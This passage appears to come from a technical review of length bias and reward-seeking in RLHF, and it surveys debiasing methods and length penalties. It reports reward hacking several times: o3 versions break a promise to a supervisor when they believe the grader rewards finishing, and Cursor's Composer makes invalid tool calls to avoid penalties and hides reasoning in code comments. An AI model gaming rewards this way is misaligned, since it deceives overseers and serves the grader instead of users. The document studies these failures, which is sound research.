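Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the user want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. They then measured

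grader gap = rate(grader wants the style, users do not) − rate(users want the style, grader does not)

where each rate is how often the model used the style. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. In other versions, the conflict was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

The method needs the conflict because a model that was told only that the grader liked a certain style might use it because it assumed users liked it too. As a check, the researchers trained models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right target in most tests.

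The researchers applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap increased during the run. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gaps changed much less.

The models also followed the grader's preferences on more serious matters. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

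If a model like this believed that graders favoured long answers or many tests, it might produce them even when it knew that users did not want them. It could form that belief from raters' past choices or from reading about how companies train models.

The researchers measured neither length nor tests, so the study does not show that this happens with either. The closest feature they measured was defensive error handling, which adds code to catch failures, and the main results average it with two other style features. The fictional grader was an automatic code grader rather than a human rater. The results also come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the coding evaluations, one consisting of programming exercises and the other combining coding with a moral dilemma.

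Researchers could use the same method to test the idea directly. They could lead one copy of a coding agent to believe that graders reward extra tests while developers dislike them, and lead another copy to believe the reverse. If the number of tests followed what each copy believed graders prefer, that would be evidence of reward-seeking. The number would differ little between the copies if writing extra tests were a habit that did not depend on beliefs about the grader.

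### How to tell the causes apart

The clearest comparison would train three copies of the same base model on the same examples and automatically checked tasks, using the same algorithm. The first copy would get no preference training. The second would also learn from raters who compare outputs but don't have to use them. The third would also learn from raters who have to use the answers or maintain the code, and who earn less if this takes longer.

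If long answers and extra tests arise mainly because raters overlook the work these create, the copy trained by raters who move on should write the longest answers and the most permanent tests. If all three copies write about the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as imitation or the checked tasks. If both sets of ratings increase length by a similar amount, the extra detail may be worth the work it creates for people.

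Smaller changes to the experiment could then help to identify the other causes.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce length or tests |
|---|---|
| Raters overlook costs | Use raters who bear the costs |
| Checked answers make tokens free | Charge for tokens in the reward |
| GRPO favours long mistakes | Remove the division by answer length |
| Imitation | Train on shorter examples or code with fewer tests |
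| Instructions | Remove the request for tests |
| Many readers | Tell the model who will use the output |
| Reward-seeking | Convince the model that graders prefer less |

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) nearly make one part of this comparison in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They used GRPO to train chat models with a learned reward model, and reasoning models with automatic checks. The table shows average output lengths for an 8-billion-parameter chat model and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

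| Reward in training | Test | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Learned reward model | AlpacaEval (chat) | 778 | 1,670 |
| Checked answers | AIME 2024 (maths) | 13,213 | 11,079 |
| Checked answers | MATH500 (maths) | 3,994 | 5,006 |
| Checked answers | LiveCodeBench (code) | 11,496 | 10,956 |
| Checked answers | MultiPL-E (code) | 4,121 | 4,794 |

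Outputs doubled in length with the learned reward. Rewards based on checked answers changed length less, sometimes increasing it and sometimes reducing it. These rewards also produced some waste, since the reasoning model used 25% more tokens on MATH500 with no gain in accuracy.

The contrast suggests that the learned reward favoured length more strongly, but the two groups also differed in their starting models and training prompts. The reasoning model already wrote very long outputs, so there was more to cut. Li, Lou and colleagues did not compare ratings from people who had to spend the extra time reading with ratings from people who did not, so the doubling could mean either that raters overlooked the reading time or that they really preferred more detail.

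## Removing length bias from reward models

If a learned reward pushes a model towards longer answers, one remedy is to take length out of the reward. Most methods for doing this treat a reward model's score as the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(length of y)

Here q is the quality of answer y to prompt x, and b is a bonus that depends only on the answer's length. The aim is to estimate b, remove it and train the policy on q alone. But raters' choices reflect only the sum of q and b, so every method needs a further assumption to separate them, and it misestimates both where that assumption fails.

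Singhal and colleagues tried to prevent a length bonus by balancing their training data, but this worked on only some datasets. Later researchers have changed the reward model, its scores or the pairs it learns from.

### A reward model with two outputs

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, or heads, instead of one: a head that scores quality and a head that scores length. They trained the sum of the two scores on ordinary preference data with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

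That loss alone does not make the heads specialise, so the researchers added a term for training to minimise:

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

The reward model has two heads, one for quality and one for length. One loss term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards 1. Another term pushes the two heads to use different features of the answer. After training the reward model, the researchers discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

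The researchers tested the method on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The quality head's score had a rank correlation with length of 0.01, compared with 0.42 for a standard reward model, and it predicted raters' choices almost as accurately (69.2% versus 70.1%). Eight college students then compared answers from policies trained on this score with those from policies trained on a standard reward minus a length penalty. The researchers matched the policies' average lengths, and the students preferred the two-headed method's answers in every matchup.

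Despite the near-zero correlation, the quality head still favoured longer answers. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality head agreed with them in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. These figures imply that it picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model.

Both results are possible because the correlation is calculated across answers to many prompts, while each of these choices is between two answers to the same prompt.

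### When the longer answer is better

Some of those longer answers were probably better, and if so, a reward model that has to ignore length loses useful evidence of quality.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on WebGPT, the dataset on which Singhal and colleagues found the strongest reliance on length. It compared a standard reward model with one trained on balanced data, a two-headed model and its own adaptive model.

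| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Wrong when raters chose the longer answer | Wrong when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Two-headed | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing the data and using two heads each made the reward model much more accurate when raters preferred the shorter answer. But each also more than doubled its errors when raters preferred the longer one, and overall accuracy fell.

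Bu and colleagues attribute the new errors to prompts where people want a long answer, such as "Explain to me like I'm five". They contrast these with specific questions, such as what gives garlic its spice, where people want a direct reply. But they sorted the test data only by whether raters had chosen the longer answer, so the prompts where raters did so may include some where the rater simply liked padding. The table therefore shows that the corrections reduced agreement with raters. Whether that made the reward models worse depends on why the raters chose the longer answers.

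In some settings, length predicts quality very well. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer output would have been much more accurate. The study also had a model rewrite outputs to reverse which was longer, and asked judges to compare the pairs again. This did not isolate length bias, because rewriting an answer to a target length can also change its quality.

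The adaptive model keeps the quality and length heads and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

score = quality score + w(prompt) · length score

The weight w can be high when a prompt asks for a full explanation and low when it asks a quick factual question. The model learns w from the same preference data as everything else.

Policies trained on this score wrote an average of 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the standard reward and 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 28%, and the rest were ties. The two-headed method's policy won 28% of its comparisons with the standard policy and lost 31%.

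The gain in reward model accuracy is less secure. With two other starting models, the adaptive version was slightly less accurate than the standard one (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%), though still more accurate than the balanced and two-headed versions. The adaptive version seems to recover most of the accuracy that a uniform correction loses. But the weight comes from raters' choices, so if raters overlook reading time whenever a prompt asks for an explanation, the model will learn to reward length on those prompts.

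### Adding length to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Ermon and colleagues changed the training loss in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In the two sets of human preferences they used, the chosen answers were on average only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for dialogue, and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries), but standard DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data.

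Their method starts from the goal of maximising reward minus a charge of α per token. Write h(y) for DPO's implied reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)). The loss for each pair is then

−log sigmoid( h(chosen) − h(rejected) + α(length of chosen − length of rejected) )

Adding the length term, rather than subtracting it, discourages length because the loss compares a prediction with the rater's actual choice. When the rater chooses the longer answer, the term already explains part of that choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. It has more to learn when the rater chooses the shorter answer.

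Suppose α is 0.01, a value the researchers used for dialogue. At the start of training, h is zero for every answer. A pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer already has a predicted probability of 73%, so it influences the policy with a weight of 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Standard DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5.

Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the datasets' preferred answers. They then compared runs that used the length term with standard DPO runs whose answers had the same average length. To match that length, the standard runs needed a much larger β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Win rates with the length term were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries, so it was a better way to get short answers than a larger β.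 When only the length term changed, answers became much shorter and win rates did not differ significantly.

The study also helps explain why DPO overshoots the lengths in its data. DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on the datasets' own answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policy wrote. A developer who tested the implied reward only on existing data would have missed the problem, much as MiniMax did in its checks before training.

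*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a later variant produced outputs 10–40% shorter and performed better. The weak point in Park and colleagues' version is α, a single number that the researchers choose by hand and apply equally to questions that need one word and questions that need a page.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and developers often use one that someone else trained. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) therefore corrects the reward model's scores without changing the model. The method needs only a collection of answers, with the length and score of each.

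The method estimates the typical score at each length by local regression, which fits a line to the scores of answers of similar length and gives the most weight to those closest in length. It then corrects each answer's score by subtracting the typical score for its length.

As an invented example, suppose a reward model typically scores 300-word answers at 1.8 and 100-word answers at 1.0. For one prompt, it scores a 300-word answer at 2.2 and a 100-word answer at 1.6. The long answer scores 0.6 higher, but length alone would predict a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the typical score for each length leaves the long answer with 0.4 and the short one with 0.6, so the short answer now ranks higher.

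Huang and colleagues applied this to 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Scores rose by an average of 2.93 points, compared with 2.18 when they subtracted a fixed penalty per character instead. Combining the two methods raised scores by 3.11.

RewardBench gives an advantage to any correction that favours short answers, though. The researchers point out that always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of the benchmark right, and about 90% of its hardest chat questions. The largest average gain came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length bonus, which makes a reward model score shorter answers higher. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the benchmark's bias towards short answers.

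The results for trained policies do not depend on that quirk. Huang and colleagues used original and corrected scores to label preference data for DPO, then measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and one of the reward models, the win rate was 41.8% with the original scores and 51.4% with the corrected ones. The average answer was also shorter with the corrected scores, at 1,867 characters instead of 2,404. The fixed penalty did nearly as well, with a win rate of 50.0% and an average of 1,989 characters, but it can fail on reward models whose scores have a very different scale.

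The method assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average. Huang and colleagues accept that this can be false, for instance if every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible. They add a setting that controls how much of the estimated bonus to subtract, but to choose it, a developer would need to know how strongly length and quality are actually correlated.

A more serious problem is that the curve mixes answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found that this calibration cut the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger in three of four recent reward models, with shorter answers now getting higher rewards. On school maths problems, it became stronger in all four, with longer answers getting higher rewards.

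Suppose, as an invented example, that answers to quick questions are short and score about 1, while answers to requests for explanation are long and score about 2. Within each group, length does not affect the score. A curve of score against length fitted to both groups together still rises, so subtracting it takes more away from the longer of two answers to the same prompt and creates a preference for brevity. If the long answers had the lower scores, subtracting the curve would create a preference for length instead.

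*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a finished reward model, but targets several surface features at once, including bold text, exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs. This makes sense because, as Lamparth and colleagues warn, removing one bias can redirect optimisation towards another.

### Fitting a curve during training

The bonus for length need not grow at a steady rate. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. They then train a small neural network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. Finally, they alternate between training the two models. They update the small network to fit how scores now depend on length, and train the reward model to predict raters' choices with scores that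 the small network cannot predict.

In their data, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, sometimes falling slightly. A fixed penalty per token would correct poorly for a bias of this shape. If the length bonus grows steadily to one point over the first 100 tokens and then stops, a penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels it exactly for answers of up to 100 tokens. But the same penalty subtracts three points from a 300-token answer, whose length bonus was only one point.

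Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a standard reward model, using Qwen2.5-7B for both. With their method, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when raters had chosen the longer answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. The researchers take the narrower gap between the two cases as a sign that the reward model had stopped using length as a shortcut.

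That is plausible, but even an unbiased judge might not be equally accurate on both groups. If longer answers are better more often than not, raters will be wrong more often when they choose the shorter answer, and a good judge should disagree with those mistakes. Forcing the two accuracies to match could then overcorrect for length bias.

The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers, and compared the picks with the starting model's ordinary answers. The length-adjusted win rate was 68.3% with the standard reward model, 71.4% with a two-headed one and 72.6% with the new method. The picks averaged 148, 115 and 125 tokens respectively, so the new method did best without choosing the shortest answers. Zhao and colleagues say it is still an open question whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detail and sometimes ask for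 it.

### Pairs that vary one thing at a time

Statistical corrections have to infer the effect of length from answers that also differ in many other ways. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) instead had GPT-4o mini rewrite existing answers. In one set, it kept the meaning and changed the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. In the other, it kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information. A classifier then checked whether the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

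The researchers used the rewrites with the same meaning to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They shorten A to about B's length and have the model score it again. If the model now prefers B, the extra length probably decided the original comparison. They ran this test several times on each of 49,861 pairs, all drawn from data in which the preferred answer was longer. In 47% of the pairs, the preference flipped in more than half of the tests.

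They then trained reward models on the flipped pairs, marking B as better than the shortened A. They also added pairs in which an original answer was preferred to an equally long version with worse content. Without these, a model would learn to discount length without learning to judge content instead.

Kim and colleagues tested the result on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. A standard reward model matched 24.9% of these votes, a two-headed one 46.3% and the retrained one 49.3%. On the first version of RewardBench, the retrained model's average accuracy was 50.6%, up from 48.6%. Random guessing would score about 50% on both tests, so these reward models had largely stopped favouring length but had not become good at judging content.

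The policies improved more clearly. Reinforcement learning with the retrained reward model produced answers about 45% shorter than training with the standard one. The length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The unadjusted rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%, so the measured improvement depends heavily on how one accounts for length.

The main risk is that rewriting an answer to change its length also changes its content. If shortening A removes something useful, B may be the better answer, and a real difference in content will be recorded in the training data as an effect of length. No person judged the flipped pairs, so their labels depend on how a reward model scored the rewrites. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

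Fein and colleagues use their maths problems to judge corrections for length bias without requiring length and score to be unrelated. A correction should make the reward model as accurate on long correct solutions as on short ones, without reducing its accuracy on the short ones.

### An unbiased score still has no price for length

Even a perfect correction for length bias would leave the user's time and effort out of the reward. The corrected model would not reward padding, but it could still reward a slightly useful paragraph that takes far too long to read.

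In the earlier worked example, each test costs the user 2. Five tests bring a benefit of 21.5, and 23 tests bring 38.1. A score that measured the benefit perfectly would therefore be 16.6 points higher for 23 tests, although after costs they leave the user 19.4 points worse off than five tests.

A correction could go further and remove every relationship between the score and the number of tests. Fixes with five tests and fixes with 23 would then score the same on average. Training would generally not push the model to add or remove tests, so a model that started out writing 23 could keep doing so. For training to bring the number down to five, the reward has to fall by 2 for each added test while still crediting the test's value.

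Removing the relationship between length and reward can even discard information about the burden that raters did notice. If they feel a quarter of the burden, their ratings include a penalty of 0.5 per test, which is too small but better than none. A method that treats any link between length and reward as bias will remove this penalty along with the bonus.

Park and colleagues subtract an amount, α, for every token. They chose α by trying several values and comparing answer lengths and win rates, and they do not present it as a measure of anyone's time or money. In one comparison they used 0.01 per token for dialogue and 0.05 for summaries, though nothing suggests that a token in a summary takes five times as much of a reader's time.

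None of these studies corrected a reward model for the number of tests in a code change. The calibration method could be adapted to do this, since it works with any feature a program can count. Huang and colleagues also used it on headings, lists and bold text, which raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.86 points. For tests, a developer would have to assume that fixes with many tests are on average no better than fixes with few, which is doubtful. The resulting curve would show how a reward model usually scores a fix with fifteen tests, but the developer would still need data on how long people spend reviewing, running and maintaining those tests.

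## Counting the cost in ratings and rewards, and the side effects

Developers can make ratings reflect the burden of long answers and excess tests by telling raters about it or having them deal with it themselves. They can also leave the ratings alone and subtract a penalty from the reward based on the number of tokens and tests, which is easier because a program can count both.

### Showing raters the cost

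The simplest change is to show raters the cost of each output beside it, including the tokens and minutes it took and the size of the code change. This could help even if it only partly works. In the earlier worked example, raters who feel a quarter of the cost prefer 23 tests, which leaves the user worse off than having no tests. If the figures made them feel half of the cost, they would prefer 11 tests, and the user would be better off than with none.

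Showing raters the figures could also backfire. Scale AI's users favoured replies that took longer to load, so a rater who sees "14 minutes" might take it as a sign of careful work. Raters are less likely to see "two and a half hours of review and upkeep" as a virtue than "15 tests", but someone has to estimate the hours first.

Stiennon and colleagues, LMSYS and Scale AI did not vary what people knew about costs, so their studies can't show whether cost figures change choices. In a direct test, two randomly assigned groups of raters would compare the same pairs of outputs, and only one group would see the figures. Even then, raters might pick the shorter output because they guess that the researchers want them to. A third group that saw figures for some harmless feature could help detect this.

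Written instructions are cheaper, and OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT mentioned overly long answers. But such an instruction doesn't specify how much length should count against an answer. Developers can instead have people rate verbosity separately from helpfulness and correctness, as in the HelpSteer dataset, and then decide how much to subtract for it. Lamparth and colleagues describe a reward model, ArmoRM, that subtracts a multiple of predicted verbosity from its other scores. However, its developers chose the multiple to remove the correlation with verbosity, not to reflect reading time.

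Rating whole conversations would address Schulman's concern about single messages, because a short first answer would get credit if one quick follow-up settled the matter. But raters would have to read more and would give less information about each reply, since a conversation with five replies would yield one judgement instead of five.

Maintenance work is harder to include in ratings because it may come months later. A company could ask the developer who merged a change to rate it again after three months, test by test. That developer would know how much trouble the tests had caused, but not what would have gone wrong without them. The ratings would also cover only merged changes, and the company might be training a different model by the time it got them.

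### Feedback from real use

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model partly on how customers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company turns billions of tokens of customer interactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it. In tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

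These users wait for the agent and need its code, so their reactions can reflect burdens that a hired rater never feels. But most of the feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, long before anyone has to maintain the code. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is also a poor measure of a test's value, because developers rarely delete tests and a useless one may stay as long as a useful one.

Cursor originally discarded examples in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

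In a subtler case, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues blame the reward function rather than users forgiving questions more readily than bad code. Part of the reward came from the edits themselves, so the model could not lose reward on code it had not written. The rate of editing would have kept falling sharply if the company had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

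Suppose, with invented figures, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit loses 3 and a question earns 0. An edit with probability p of being good is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

on average. Ignoring what happens after the question, the agent does better to ask whenever p is below 75%. If answering takes the user time worth 0.5, it should ask only when p is below 62.5%. In between, it asks questions that aren't worth the user's time, because the reward treats them as free.

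The same can happen with any action that the reward does not penalize. Penalizing writing code but not asking questions produces too many questions, and penalizing a long final answer but not long reasoning could produce too much reasoning. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often but judge a complete outcome. Such feedback would cover more of the agent's actions, but still not the later upkeep.

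### Charging for length

The most direct length penalty subtracts a fixed price for each token:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)

Training then favours more text only as long as each token raises the score by more than the penalty λ. Choosing λ is difficult because reward-model scores are not in minutes or dollars. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, an extra 100 tokens must raise the score by 1 point to break even. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1-point gain means that raters would prefer the longer answer 73% of the time. Developers have to decide whether that is a reasonable threshold for taking up more of the reader's time.

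A fixed penalty on length also treats every short answer alike. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reasons before it generates a query, notes that an answer may be short because the task was easy or because the model guessed. A long answer may be repetitive or contain a necessary step. The report also warns against rewarding an exact length, since a model can reach the target by repeating itself.

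Several methods avoid some of these problems. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three:

- ThinkPrune cuts off each answer at a fixed number of tokens and rewards it only if what remains is correct. Answers already under the limit face no pressure to get shorter.
- L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and subtracts α times the distance from it in either direction. A user can then choose the length.
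- A method from the developers of the Kimi models compares answers to the same problem. A correct answer gets a bonus proportional to 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest). A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

With the Kimi formula, correct answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens get rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Answers of 200, 210 and 220 tokens get the same rewards, although the longest is only 20 tokens longer than the shortest. The method rewards an answer for being shorter than the others, regardless of how much time or money that saves.

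L1 lets readers choose the length of an answer, which may be better than any length penalty a developer could set. This helps less with tests, because the person who asks for a code change may not be the one who maintains the code.

Making the penalty depend on success protects against a common failure. *HMPO* (2026) warns that under a simple penalty a model may give short wrong answers to collect the reward for brevity, so its method gives wrong answers no reward for being short. *FrogNano* (2026) uses a similar rule for a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. A successful run earns 1 if it uses at most N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it uses n tokens, where n > N. The count includes the agent's reasoning and commands but not tool output, so it covers the tokens used to write a test but not the results that the test prints.

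Coding agents can use time in many ways, and a penalty on one may not cover the others. The training in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalises agent responses of more than 2,048 tokens in a single turn. This discourages long turns but gives the agent no direct reason to take fewer turns.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses a broader charge. It adds up thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool output, the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, each with its own weight. If x is the total, the penalty is

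C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. The cost of a little more work is (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as the total grows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for instance, another unit of work costs 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 after 99 units. Cursor wants the agent to answer easy requests quickly and think longer about hard ones, and found that the penalty encouraged efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once.

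Composer 2's training therefore penalizes running tests. But the penalty is based on the agent's work rather than the developer's later work, so the formula treats a temporary script and a permanent test of the same size alike. The fifteenth test also adds less to the penalty than the first, even though a developer may need just as long to review it. Composer 2's training also rewards coding style, but the Composer 2 report does not mention a reward for the upkeep of tests.

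During training, Composer 2 also began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor does not say why. If the reward penalised thinking tokens more than code tokens, moving the reasoning into comments would have reduced the penalty but left more text for later readers of the code to deal with. Cursor monitors for such behaviour and sometimes adds a new reward to correct it.

### Letting quality decide first

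For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, no automatic check can identify which answers are good enough to reward for brevity. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, show why this makes length penalties risky. GRPO and similar methods favour answers that score above their group's average. When the scores are close together, even a small adjustment for length can move an answer across that average.

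Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.66. The average is 0.75, so training favours the first three. If the fourth gets a bonus of 0.12 for being short, the average rises to 0.78. Training now discourages the third answer, although its quality and reward are the same as before.

Weng and colleagues used stored answers and three sources of quality scores to measure how often an existing length-control method reversed the direction of training. With the original graded scores, it did so for 11.73% of answers. When they reduced the same scores to pass or fail, the figure fell to 0.30%.

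Their own method, QGLAS, first works out each answer's advantage from quality alone. It then changes the advantage to

A' = A + λ_g · h

Here h is between 0 and 1, and is above zero only for positive-advantage answers that are shorter than the average for that group. The weight λ_g shrinks as the good answers differ more in quality. Since the method only adds to positive advantages, it can't change their sign.

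The table compares two models, each trained four ways: with QGLAS, with no length control, with the earlier GR³ method, and with the earlier method that NVIDIA describes using for its Nemotron 3 Nano model. It shows average scores over three benchmarks and average tokens, including reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
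| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| NVIDIA's method | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS cut about 32% of the tokens while keeping almost all of the improvement from training. GR³ kept about 75% of the improvement, which rose to about 87% when the researchers cancelled its reversed updates, so reversals seem to explain part of the difference. The evidence is weaker for GLM-4.7-Flash, which they trained only once with each method, and an AI judge scored two of the three benchmarks.

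The principle behind QGLAS also has a drawback when the quality scores leave out some of the work an answer creates. If raters feel only a quarter of the upkeep, they may rate a fix with 23 tests above average, and QGLAS would then never discourage it. The method could only encourage shorter alternatives more strongly, with a bonus that depends on the spread of the scores, not on how much time the shorter answer would save.

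### A penalty that shortened answers and lowered accuracy

Even when a length penalty works as intended, it may change something else. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a KL penalty weight of 0.02. The reward was

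r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They trained four models with different random seeds at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
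| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Ability to tell right answers from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. With the strongest penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, and the model was less accurate on TriviaQA but more confident. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

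Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that removing one bias from the reward lets training exploit another. Their explanation is that admitting uncertainty takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A model trained to be brief may therefore shorten its answers by dropping caveats rather than claims.

That could explain the extra confidence, but dropping caveats would not by itself make an answer wrong. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward, or whether it refused more questions.

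The harm also depends on the size of the penalty. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and λ = 4 brought the length back to about where it started. Chance could explain the fall in TriviaQA accuracy at that setting. The clear damage came at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length. To offset that penalty, an answer with 100 extra tokens had to be one that raters would choose more than 99.9% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. The experiment shows that a harsh penalty can do harm that common checks miss, but it gives weaker evidence that mild ones do. It also covers only one model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

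A length penalty may affect other traits. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, they found that answers siding with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Pressure to be brief could therefore favour telling people what they want to hear. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave up an answer when a user questioned it.

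### Why a fixed test set can miss the harm

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the policy's true quality and to the biases that the correction did not target.

| True quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

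The outcome can also depend on the dataset developers used to fit the correction, which they treat as a separate problem. Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong, in which case a weaker version will help, or because length carried real information about quality, in which case there may be no version that helps. Developers can tell which cause applies by trying a range of weaker corrections.

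Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always tell these outcomes apart, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters to the user. The correction removes length from the sum. If the three features follow a normal distribution among the starting model's answers, then in the best policy under a KL penalty

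change in average quality = −Cov(length, quality)/β

change in average confidence = −Cov(length, confidence)/β

Both covariances are computed over the starting model's own answers, so a test set from another source does not measure them. The same reward model, with the same passing score, can therefore produce any of four outcomes.

| In the starting model's answers | Outcome of removing length |
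|---|---|
| Shorter answers are better, and confidence is unrelated to length | Successful mitigation |
| Shorter answers are better, and longer ones are more confident | Contaminated success |
| Longer answers are slightly better and more confident | Harmful bias substitution |
| Longer answers are better, and confidence is unrelated to length | Overcorrection |

The result does not apply to every fixed test set. If the set consists of the starting model's own answers and the developer knows β, the developer can predict the outcome of training by reweighting those answers. The prediction becomes unreliable when training moves towards answers that the starting model rarely gives.

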